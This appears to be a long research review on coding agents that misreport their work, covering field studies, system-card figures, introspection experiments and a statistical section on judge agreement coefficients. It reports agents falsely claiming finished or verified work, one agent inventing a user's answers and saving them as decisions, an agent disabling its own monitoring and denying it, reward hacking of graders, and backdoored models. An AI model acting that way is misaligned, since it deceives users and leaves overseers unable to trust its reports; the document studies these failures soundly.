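Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something, and classed 22.58% of these episodes (about 3,640) as inaccurate self-reporting. In one such case, an agent might say that an upload or a test had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. Since one session can contain several of these episodes, at most 18% of sessions contained one.

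The study relies on developers' objections to identify over-claims, so it misses any that developers don't notice, and in a long session they may notice few. It can also count honest mistakes as over-claims. If an agent repairs a button and wrongly reports that it works, the report is inaccurate, but the agent did make the repair.

The labels have better human validation than those in OverclaimBench. GPT-5.4 extracted and classified the episodes, and two experts reviewed a random sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. On another 100 episodes, the model's label for the type of problem matched the experts' agreed label 84% of the time. The experts had matched each other 79% of the time before they discussed their differences. Tang and colleagues' judge is therefore better tested than Smyth and colleagues' judge, but Tang and colleagues have a weaker reference.

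The same study found that problems became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. That share can grow without agents becoming less honest if other errors fall faster. A change in the mix of sessions could also raise it, because command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months and self-reporting problems were more common in them (26.7% of episodes) than in code editors (20.4%). Within each type of session, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

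Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a much lower figure than Tang and colleagues, although both used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript for "overselling", meaning that a user who read only the agent's messages would think the work more complete or better verified than the evidence supported. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. Cases counted as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

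In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply sixteen times. Each time, the agent made up a specific answer, and it then saved these answers as the user's decisions. To avoid false alarms, Transluce had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every severe verdict, and its researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric. This procedure doesn't find severe cases that the judge missed, so the 1.8% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

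### Developers' own measurements

AI companies score false reports of work too, and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its GPT-5.6 card.

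For the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing (reported in Digital Applied, 2026). The summaries were dishonest 65.2% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement, yet Fable 5 misled in 40% of its OverclaimBench runs.

The two results are compatible. In Anthropic's test, the session contains the failures, so the model only has to repeat them. When an agent reviews 240 files and skips some, no error message appears. To report the gap, the agent has to track which files it opened and compare them with the full list. A model could be honest about every failure it sees and still do this badly. It could also have learned to be honest mainly in situations like those its developer tests. We can't tell from the two rates alone which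 explanation is right.

Newer system cards add reasons for caution. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but the pressure comes from system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows to be false, so the finding doesn't directly concern reports of work. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which reports both points. A low rate of false claims in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI similarly warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that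 an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI also publishes individual incidents. In one from October 2026, reported in ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent removed a program's monitoring and then told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra. The agent denied something it had done, which is strictly the opposite of an over-claim. The incident shows that a current model can misreport its own actions during real work, but without a count of comparable jobs it doesn't show how often this happens.

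### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Measurement | What the agent claimed | What the claim was checked against | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | That it read every file, or nothing about the gap | Record of tool calls | 80.4% of incomplete reviews, 54.6% of all reviews |
| Guo and colleagues | An answer or a download, with no mention of the obstacle | Obstacle built into the task | 54% to 76%, averaged over models, by type of task |
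| Tang and colleagues | Success, completion or readiness | The developer's objection | 22.6% of episodes with an objection |
| Transluce | Work more complete or better verified than it was | Full transcript | Severe cases in 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions |
| Anthropic's test, from Digital Applied | A summary of a failed coding session | Failures known to be in the session | 3.7% to 65.2% of summaries, by model |

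Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because some count reviews, while others count episodes, sessions or summaries. The studies also differ in how often the agent had a failure to hide. Guo and colleagues made every task fail, whereas in many ordinary sessions the agent finishes the work and can report it truthfully without looking bad. High and low rates can therefore both be right. If agents left 3% of ordinary tasks unfinished and misled users about 80% of those, they would mislead users in 2.4% of all tasks. Estimating a rate for everyday work from a laboratory rate requires knowing how often agents leave everyday work unfinished, which none of these studies measures.

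Every row in the table concerns what an agent did or achieved, so the rates also can't be applied to agents' reports of what they used.

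## Why do agents' reports depart from what happened?

An agent can over-claim without lying, because a lie requires the speaker to believe something other than what it says. The agent may have no record of what influenced it, the question may encourage a long list, or another agent may have misinformed it. Training may also have rewarded reports that make work look finished. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same report, but they predict different errors, so experiments can partly distinguish them.

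### A report is a new prediction

When a researcher asks the shop agent which documents it used, the model generates an answer from the task, the documents it opened, its script and the question. It kept no list of causes while it wrote the script. A stranger reading the same text might also answer "the schema, the test plan and the style guide", since all three documents are there and look relevant. If agents produce reports this way, they will over-claim items that look influential but had no effect, and omit real influences that look unlikely.

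People can overlook what influenced them and credit something that did not. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically found the solution, which was to swing a cord like a pendulum, within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier been shown a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had found to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

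In one of their own experiments, which was close to an ablation, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only after reading the extract without it predicted almost the same effect, although they couldn't have been remembering one. Both groups were probably judging what would plausibly move a reader.

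The experiment compared group averages, so it can't show that any particular student was wrong. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to misreport, so their results don't estimate how often people misreport in general. They accept that people are sometimes right about their reasons, but argue that this happens when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible, as the schema is in the shop example.

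Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ran a similar test on language models. They asked quiz questions with a user's suggested answer, and told the model to end with a line that began "RELIED ON:" and named any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it and gave the same answer in at most one of the four repeats. It counted as non-influential if the model gave the same answer in at least three repeats, or hadn't adopted the suggestion. The table shows how often five of the eleven frontier models credited the suggestion.

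| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Nine of the eleven models under-claimed, crediting between 1% and 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini credited suggestions almost regardless of whether they had influenced its answers. Only 282 of up to 3,416 had, so roughly nine in ten of its credits were false by this test. Some of those credits would be true under the broader definition of causal use, since a suggestion that provokes the model into a different answer also affects the output.

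Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro credited a source depended heavily on the kind of source. It rarely credited users, but it credited an answer key in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in 92% of the cases where the key was influential. It also credited a neutrally worded note there in 96% of the cases where the note was not influential. As in the human results, the model seems to follow a general expectation about which sources matter. It could also have learned to avoid reporting that it followed a user.

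A researcher could test this explanation by giving the agent's transcript to a second model and asking it which documents the agent had used. If the second model were right as often as the agent, the agent's report would add no information beyond the transcript.

Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer, instead of a report written afterwards, doesn't avoid the problem. In one case from *Project Ariadne*, the researchers replaced an agent's first reasoning step about global warming with a premise that denied human influence on the climate, and the agent still reached almost the same answer. The paper concludes that the written reasoning was a justification after the fact. But the agent may have recognised the false premise and corrected it in later steps, in which case some of the reasoning did affect the answer.

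Zhou and colleagues found a clearer gap between reasoning and report. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to acknowledge in its reasoning when a suggestion was influencing its answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions the model credited and the share of non-influential ones it didn't credit. Guessing scores 0.50. The reasoning scored 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50. The model could acknowledge a suggestion's influence in its reasoning and then report in the final line that it had relied on nothing.

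### Can a model consult its own internal state?

In principle, an agent's report could draw on more than the visible text. As a model writes, it uses internal values computed for earlier words, and these may carry traces of what influenced it. Researchers disagree about whether models can put these traces into words.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does not count a model's description of its internal state as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier outputs. An agent that names the schema because it can see "client_ref" in its script would fail this standard, even though its report is correct.

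In the usual experiment, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal values and ask whether the model notices anything. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added such a pattern at one of ten positions in a text and asked three models to name the position. The words stayed the same, so the text gave no clue. The models were right in 44%, 54% and 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. They also found that small groups of attention heads, which carry information between positions, helped produce the answer. Changing what these heads attended to could change which position the model named.

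This is good evidence that a report can depend on an internal change that is not visible in the text. However, the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. One model also reported a change in 37% of the trials that had none.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that success at such tasks may show only that a model detects something unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any tampering with its internal states. Four open-weight models often reported these as tampering too, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had predicted labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well. They also cite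 a contrary result, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model with the same information.

Information can also affect an agent's behaviour without appearing in its report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it inside the model and train the model to name it without error. But their questions drew almost no more reports of it than matched controls did, with a largest excess of 2.2 percentage points.

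*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares the internal computation behind a model's decision with the computation behind its description of that decision. Across 100 characters played by one model, descriptions tended to be more accurate when the two computations overlapped more, but the correlation was weak (0.197, 95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

None of these experiments tests whether a model can identify which of several ordinary documents changed its output. Doing so is probably harder than noticing an artificial disturbance, because reading a test plan doesn't put a coding agent into an unusual state. Models may have some access to their internal states, but there is little reason yet to think that an agent relies on it when listing the items it used.

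### What the question asks for

A report form can contribute to over-claiming if its only field is "items used", because the agent has nowhere to list an item that it read and considered but didn't use. The shop agent opened the test plan but didn't use it, and leaving the plan out might suggest that the agent never looked at it. If the agent lists the plan under "items used", a researcher will count an over-claim.

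To test whether the form causes the over-claims, one could give the same agent, at the same point in its run, either the single field or separate fields for items it opened, rejected and relied on. Rerunning the agent without each item in turn would then show which entries in the "relied on" field were correct. If the form is the cause, the agent should list the test plan in one of the other fields. If the agent can't tell what influenced it, the "relied on" field should still contain false entries.

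Research on the wording of instructions offers only indirect evidence. Zhou and colleagues tried a stricter instruction that told models to name information only if the answer would change without it. Qwen3-14B then falsely credited 16% of the suggestions that hadn't influenced it, down from 21%, but omitted 41% of those that had, up from 19%. Qwen3-8B, which had omitted every influential suggestion, still omitted 96%. The stricter wording made the larger model less ready to credit a source, but didn't help it identify which suggestions had mattered. The researchers tried this instruction only on open-weight models.

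Nisbett and Wilson found a similar effect when they named a possible influence. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later gave them tasks such as naming a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When asked openly why they had chosen their answer, students almost never mentioned the pairs, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". When asked directly about the pairs, about a third said that the pairs had probably influenced them. But these reports were a poor guide to the actual effects. For some answers, no student reported an influence, while for others, the number who reported one was up to 2.4 times the number probably influenced.

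Asking models for evidence may help more. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a fictional user and asked for texts such as a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. An LLM judge found that 42% of the models' claims about the user were based on stereotypes or had no basis. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to evidence, the judge found errors in 0.7% to 4.6% of the items.

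However, the two tasks differ in more than the request for evidence, because a description of an unseen apartment has to go beyond the known facts and a list of inferences doesn't. None of these experiments varied the fields of an agent's usage report, so it is still a conjecture that agents list too many items because the form gives them nowhere else to put them.

### Rewards for looking finished

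In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at tasks and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader that can't check which files an agent opened may score a false report of a full review as highly as a true one, and higher than an honest report of a partial review. The model could then learn to write reports that look complete without learning to do the work.

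According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said that it had finished tasks when it hadn't, or invented past experiences. To correct this in GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks lacked necessary network or hardware access, some tools were disabled or returned errors, and some questions referred to missing images. OpenAI then measured how often each model's responses were deceptive.

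| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI also ran a monitor that read the models' reasoning in a large sample of representative conversations. It flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's, although these figures cover many kinds of deception besides false reports of work.

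In these tests, o3 often gave deceptive answers and its successor did so much less. The figures don't isolate the cause of the improvement, because the two models differ in other ways and the card gives no results for a GPT-5 without the honesty training. Even if the training did cause it, that wouldn't show why o3 gave deceptive answers, since rewarding a model for admitting failure could reduce false reports whatever had first produced them. OpenAI's explanation of o3's behaviour is plausible but still a conjecture.

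The improvement also seems to depend on the situation. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks in which something was broken or missing. In OverclaimBench nothing was broken or missing, and each of the three later GPT-5.6 models still misled in more than 90% of its incomplete reviews. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took fewer misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests, but that finding is about the model's actions, not its descriptions of them. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a more relevant experiment, in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken its instructions.

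To test directly whether rewards cause over-claiming, researchers could take versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning and have each write the final report for the same saved runs. The work would be identical, so any difference would lie in the reporting. If rewards are responsible, the later version should make more false claims that make the work look better, with no similar rise in false claims that make it look worse. A model that is only guessing from the text should make errors in both directions.

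One small experiment suggests that some false claims come from missing information rather than a fixed tendency to defend the work. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) examined unsupported final claims from a Qwen model that had tools to check them. The model changed all of the selected claims when the researchers gave it evidence that settled the matter, but none when they sent a comparable reply with no information. The tasks were artificial, and a Gemma model in the same study didn't make such claims.

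### Claims passed on from subagents

A main agent may see only the message that a subagent returns, not the subagent's tool calls. If the subagent reports that it read all 80 of its files but it read only 60, the main agent can repeat that claim in its final report, which is then false even though it matches everything the main agent saw.

This makes OverclaimBench's definition hard to apply. Under that definition, an agent overclaims if evidence in its own context contradicts its report, but the subagent's log may never have entered the main agent's context. The judge that Smyth and colleagues used doesn't see the messages between agents, so its labels can't show where a false claim began.

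Relaying can't be the main cause for every model. Smyth and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 appears not to use subagents unless asked, and they didn't ask it to in their main experiment. Opus 5 still falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 100 reviews. Relaying could matter more for Claude Sonnet 5, which delegated work in 61 of its 100 reviews, and for GLM-5.3, which did so in 74. A researcher could check this by comparing the subagent's log, its message to the main agent, and the final report. If the message already contains the false claim, the main agent relayed it. If the subagent disclosed the unread files in its message but the final report omits them, the main agent dropped the caveat.

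### When self-reports are informative

Some self-reports do reveal things that are hard to find by testing. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each trained to behave oddly under certain conditions. One added a poisonous ingredient to recipes, but only for fish and seafood. Such a model normally says it is helpful and harmless when asked general questions about itself. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a small add-on for each version. While the model answers, the add-on keeps active the internal pattern linked to the hidden behaviour. With it, all seven versions described their hidden behaviour in at least some answers.

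An older method, which trains one add-on on many models and applies it to new ones, worked for some of the seven and failed completely for others. Where it failed, more than 95% of the models' answers described behaviours they didn't have. The newer method roughly halves the rate of these false descriptions. However, it requires the data on which the model learned the behaviour, and it reveals lasting habits, whereas a list of used items is about what caused a single output.

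Training can improve reports about single outputs too. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models on their own responses, after correcting the "RELIED ON" line to match the results of removing the information. Balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Qwen3-8B still made errors in about one in six responses across several types of information. The training also had to cover several types, because training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone lowered its accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53.

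Zhou and colleagues don't present this as introspection. A model could do well by learning to predict, from the question, whether it would have known the answer anyway. Its report would still be a prediction, but training against measured influence would have made it more accurate.

Without such training, a model's account of its own errors can mislead anyone who uses it to compare models. Sun and colleagues had each of their 12 models audit its own texts for unsupported claims about the user. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims, the lowest share of any model, while the judge flagged 48.7%, the highest. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its claims and the judge flagged 43.1%. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them (rank correlation −0.60). With only 12 models, this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.90 to 0.06). Sun and colleagues suggest that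 the models differ in how strictly they label their own claims.

Audits were more useful for comparing texts by the same model. The researchers split each model's texts at its median number of unsupported claims, according to the judge. They calculated how often the model's own audit gave a higher error rate to a text from the worse half than to one from the better half. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 58% and 83%, and nine of the twelve scored above 75%. Some of this success may come from recognising the type of task, since descriptions of apartments contained about twice as many unsupported claims as gift recommendations. Even so, a developer could use a model's audits to choose which of its texts to check first, but shouldn't use audits to compare the reliability of different models.

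## What does an agreement score between judges measure?

An agreement score measures how consistently two judges label the same items, not how often either of them is right. The simplest score is the percentage of items on which they give the same label, but this can be high even if the judges share only a preference for one label. If two judges each answer "used" for 90% of context items and pick those items at random, they will still agree on 82% of them.

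Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, meaning the agreement two raters would reach if each kept its own share of every label but labelled independently of the other. The most they could gain over chance is $1 - p_e$, and what they actually gain is $p_o - p_e$. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

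Raters who agree less often than chance would predict get a negative kappa.

### A calculation by hand

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories. The models had tools for listing directories and reading files, but often answered from memory. A simple rule counted an answer as grounded if every identifier, file path and number in it had appeared in a tool's output. A judge model read the question, the answer and the full record of tool calls, and decided whether the record supported every factual claim.

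Over 1,917 runs, the judge called 6.4% of answers grounded and the rule called 20.9% grounded. They agreed on 77.6%, which sounds respectable. But chance alone would give

$$p_e = 0.064 \times 0.209 + 0.936 \times 0.791 \approx 0.754,$$

so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09.$$

Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to class imbalance, since both raters called most answers ungrounded. That is only part of the explanation. Their percentages imply roughly these counts:

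| | Rule: grounded | Rule: not grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: grounded | 47 | 76 | 123 |
| Judge: not grounded | 354 | 1,440 | 1,794 |
| Total | 401 | 1,516 | 1,917 |

With these totals, kappa would have reached its maximum of 0.41 if all 123 answers that the judge called grounded had also passed the rule, but 76 of them failed it. The drop from 0.41 to 0.09 therefore comes from disagreement about individual answers. The counts also don't fit the paper's interpretation that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary for grounding.

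Some of this disagreement probably arises because the judge and the rule applied different criteria. The rule automatically passes any answer without identifiers, so it counts refusals as grounded, which the judge may not have done. A low kappa can mean that two raters are applying the same standard inconsistently, but it can also occur when each is consistent and their standards differ.

### When one label is rare

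The same percentage of agreement can produce very different kappas. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an example in which 94 schoolchildren said whether they had ever smoked, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 91.5% of the children. About two thirds said they had smoked, so chance agreement was 57%, which gives a kappa of 0.80. If only 5% had said yes each time, chance agreement would have been 90.5%, and the same 91.5% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.1.

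Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, uses it to explain some very low scores. Three people labelled 200 runs on four questions, and the study compared their majority label with the labels of three LLM judges. Each cell below gives raw agreement, then kappa.

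| Did the agent... | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the required files and no others? | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| follow the instruction? | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
| leave the software environment intact? | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| avoid wasting resources? | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

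All three judges have a kappa of −0.01 on the environment question. If the figures cover all 200 runs and violations were the rarer label, only one set of counts fits them. In that set, the annotators found one violation, and all three judges missed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 3 runs, Gemini 3 Flash 14, and DeepSeek-V3.2 51. Their kappas are the same to two decimal places, even though DeepSeek-V3.2 raised 17 times as many false alarms as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

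Kappa is also extremely unstable here. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flagged the right run instead of one of its three wrong ones, its kappa would have been 0.50. Raw agreement is no more informative, because a judge that never flagged anything would have matched the annotators on 99.5% of the runs. These labels show how often each judge raises false alarms, but they include only one violation, which is far too few to show how often a judge catches real ones.

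The low kappas on the file question have a different cause. Gemini 3 Flash's two scores imply that the rarer label applied to roughly one run in seven, so a judge that always gave the more common label would have been right about 86% of the time. The other two judges were right 85.0% of the time, which is no better. But Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against the same human labels, so the rarity of one label can't explain their low kappas. Rarity also doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's kappa of −0.12 on following instructions, because Gemini 3 Flash's scores on that question imply chance agreement of only about 56%, which means neither label was rare. Do and colleagues suggest that this question was hard for the judges because they had to track an agent's actions through long logs.

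A reader needs the table of counts to tell the two causes apart. The agreement on each label is a useful summary of it. In AgentLTL, the judge and the rule together gave the label "grounded" 524 times, and 94 of those labels (18%) matched the other rater's. For "not grounded", 87% matched. Because the rarer label occurs hundreds of times here and rarely matches, the raters really do disagree. If it occurred only a handful of times, the sample would be too small to tell.

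### Other coefficients

Several alternatives to Cohen's kappa also correct for chance agreement, but they calculate it differently or accept other kinds of labels.

Fleiss' kappa, the version for three or more raters, averages agreement over all pairs of raters and calculates chance agreement from their pooled labels rather than from how often each rater uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing labels and can count some disagreements as worse than others. Cohen also introduced a weighted kappa for ordered scores in 1968, according to *Beyond kappa* (1999). With the common quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

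Gwet's AC1 makes the biggest change. For two labels, let $\pi$ be the average share of items that get the first label. AC1 sets chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which never exceeds 50% and approaches zero as one label becomes rare. In Cohen's kappa, chance agreement approaches 100% in the same situation. The AgentLTL percentages show how much this matters:

| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Score |
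|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 75.4% | 0.09 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 76.4% | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 76.4% | 0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 23.6% | 0.71 |

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend considering AC1 when one label dominates, because kappa can then be low despite high agreement. AC1 avoids kappa's instability, but it doesn't supply the information that is missing when a label is rare. Here, its value of 0.71 comes mostly from answers that both raters called ungrounded. The two raters matched on only 18% of the grounded labels, so the 0.71 would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the judge can recognise a grounded answer.

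### How high is high enough?

Many papers describe their agreement using labels from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect", above 0.60 is "substantial", above 0.40 is "moderate", above 0.20 is "fair", and above zero is "slight". A kappa of zero or below is "poor".

Landis and Koch introduced these bands to discuss an example from medical diagnosis and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on what the labels are for. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 0.85 on the file question falls in the "almost perfect" band and corresponds to 7 mismatches in 200 runs. That is accurate enough to compare two agents whose error rates differ by 30 percentage points, but it may not be if the rates differ by only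 two.

The verbal label given to an agreement score can also depend on the choice of coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that two clinicians' diagnoses of one personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The Landis–Koch scale labels the kappa "moderate" and the AC1 "substantial", although both were calculated from the same diagnoses. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying this scale to AC1.

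A kappa is also an estimate from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. An approximate standard error for $n$ items is

$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 ways of storing an agent's memories and used GPT-4o mini to mark the agents' answers as correct or wrong. To check those marks, they drew 595 answers, split evenly between the two labels, and had other models mark them again. When one rater's labels are split evenly, chance agreement is 50% whatever labels the other rater gives. GPT-4.1 nano agreed with 91.0% of the original marks, so its kappa is 0.82, with a standard error of about 0.023. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 0.87, which includes both "substantial" and "almost perfect"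 agreement. With only 60 answers, it would run from roughly 0.68 to 0.96.

This formula treats chance agreement as known, which makes it unreliable when labels are skewed. For AgentLTL it gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.17, while the full formula, which allows for sampling error in the chance term, gives 0.05 to 0.13. Both formulas assume the items are independent. But AgentLTL has only 160 questions, each used in about 12 runs (three models, two prompts and two repetitions), so both intervals are probably too narrow.

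### Repeating a judge, comparing judges and comparing with people

Papers use "agreement" for three checks that answer different questions.

| Check | Example | Agreement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge repeated | GPT-4o mini and its own earlier marks | 95.8% | Random variation in the judge |
| Two judges compared | GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano | 83.6% | Dependence on the choice of judge |
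| A judge compared with people | Gemini 3 Flash and the annotators' majority on files read | 96.5% | Departures from how people apply the rubric |

The first two examples are from Huang and colleagues. They report a kappa of 0.89 for the repeated judge, although 95.8% agreement on an evenly split sample implies about 0.92. Either figure shows only that GPT-4o mini gives stable marks. Smyth and colleagues' repeated verdicts showed the same for the OverclaimBench judge.

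Comparing different judges is a more demanding test. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with 92.6% of the original marks and GPT-4.1 nano with 91.0%, but GPT-5 nano agreed with only 83.6%, a kappa of 0.67. Using GPT-5 nano from the start would therefore have changed about one mark in six. Those changes might not affect which memory system comes out best, but Huang and colleagues did not recalculate the rankings with the other judges' marks. They also acknowledge that all four judges come from one company and that no person checked the marks. If the judges share errors, agreement between them won't reveal those errors.

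Huang and colleagues compare their results with published studies of agreement between LLM judges and people, including one in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of votes. They rightly say that this comparison gives context for their numbers but doesn't validate them. A 93% match between two OpenAI models and an 85% match between a model and people measure different things, so the first isn't a better result than the second.

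Do and colleagues compared two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with human annotators. On the file question, both judges had the same raw agreement with the annotators, and each was about as accurate as a constant answer. Comparing the judges only with each other would not necessarily have revealed this problem, because they could have matched on most runs simply by giving the common label.

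### The same judges on different questions

Agreement depends on the question as well as on the judges. In *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026), three judges labelled 12 models' responses to professional dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each judge decided whether the recommended action matched the professional rule for the case, then classified the justification, for example as an appeal to that rule or to a general moral intuition.

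| Pair of judges | Action: agreement, kappa | Justification: agreement, alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 90.8%, 0.45 | 69.3%, 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Command A | 90.7%, 0.40 | 56.4%, 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Command A | 95.3%, 0.58 | 58.7%, 0.30 |

All three pairs matched far more often on actions than on justifications, yet the first pair's coefficient is lower for actions (0.45) than for justifications (0.51). Kappa and alpha aren't identical measures, but most of the reversal comes from how the labels were distributed. The models nearly always recommended an appropriate action, so one label dominated and chance agreement was about 83%. The justifications were spread over several categories, so chance agreement was only about 37%. A reader who saw only the coefficients would conclude that this pair found actions harder to judge.

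Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi then recalculated their main results with each judge's labels alone, which is more informative than any coefficient. Average appropriateness stayed between 93.1% and 96.8%. The share of responses that cited the correct professional framework varied more, from 50.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna's labels and 49.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's to 28.9% with Command A's. Even so, the judges ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.98). Command A seems to apply a stricter standard to every model when deciding whether a response cites the right framework. The labels are therefore good enough to rank the models but not to establish how often a model cites the right framework.

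An overall agreement coefficient can also hide disagreement about one kind of case. By majority vote, the judges found that models protected institutional secrets appropriately in 88.2% of high-stakes cases but only 9.9% of low-stakes ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's own labels show no such gap (75.0% and 75.6%). Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore treat the result as an illustration rather than a finding.

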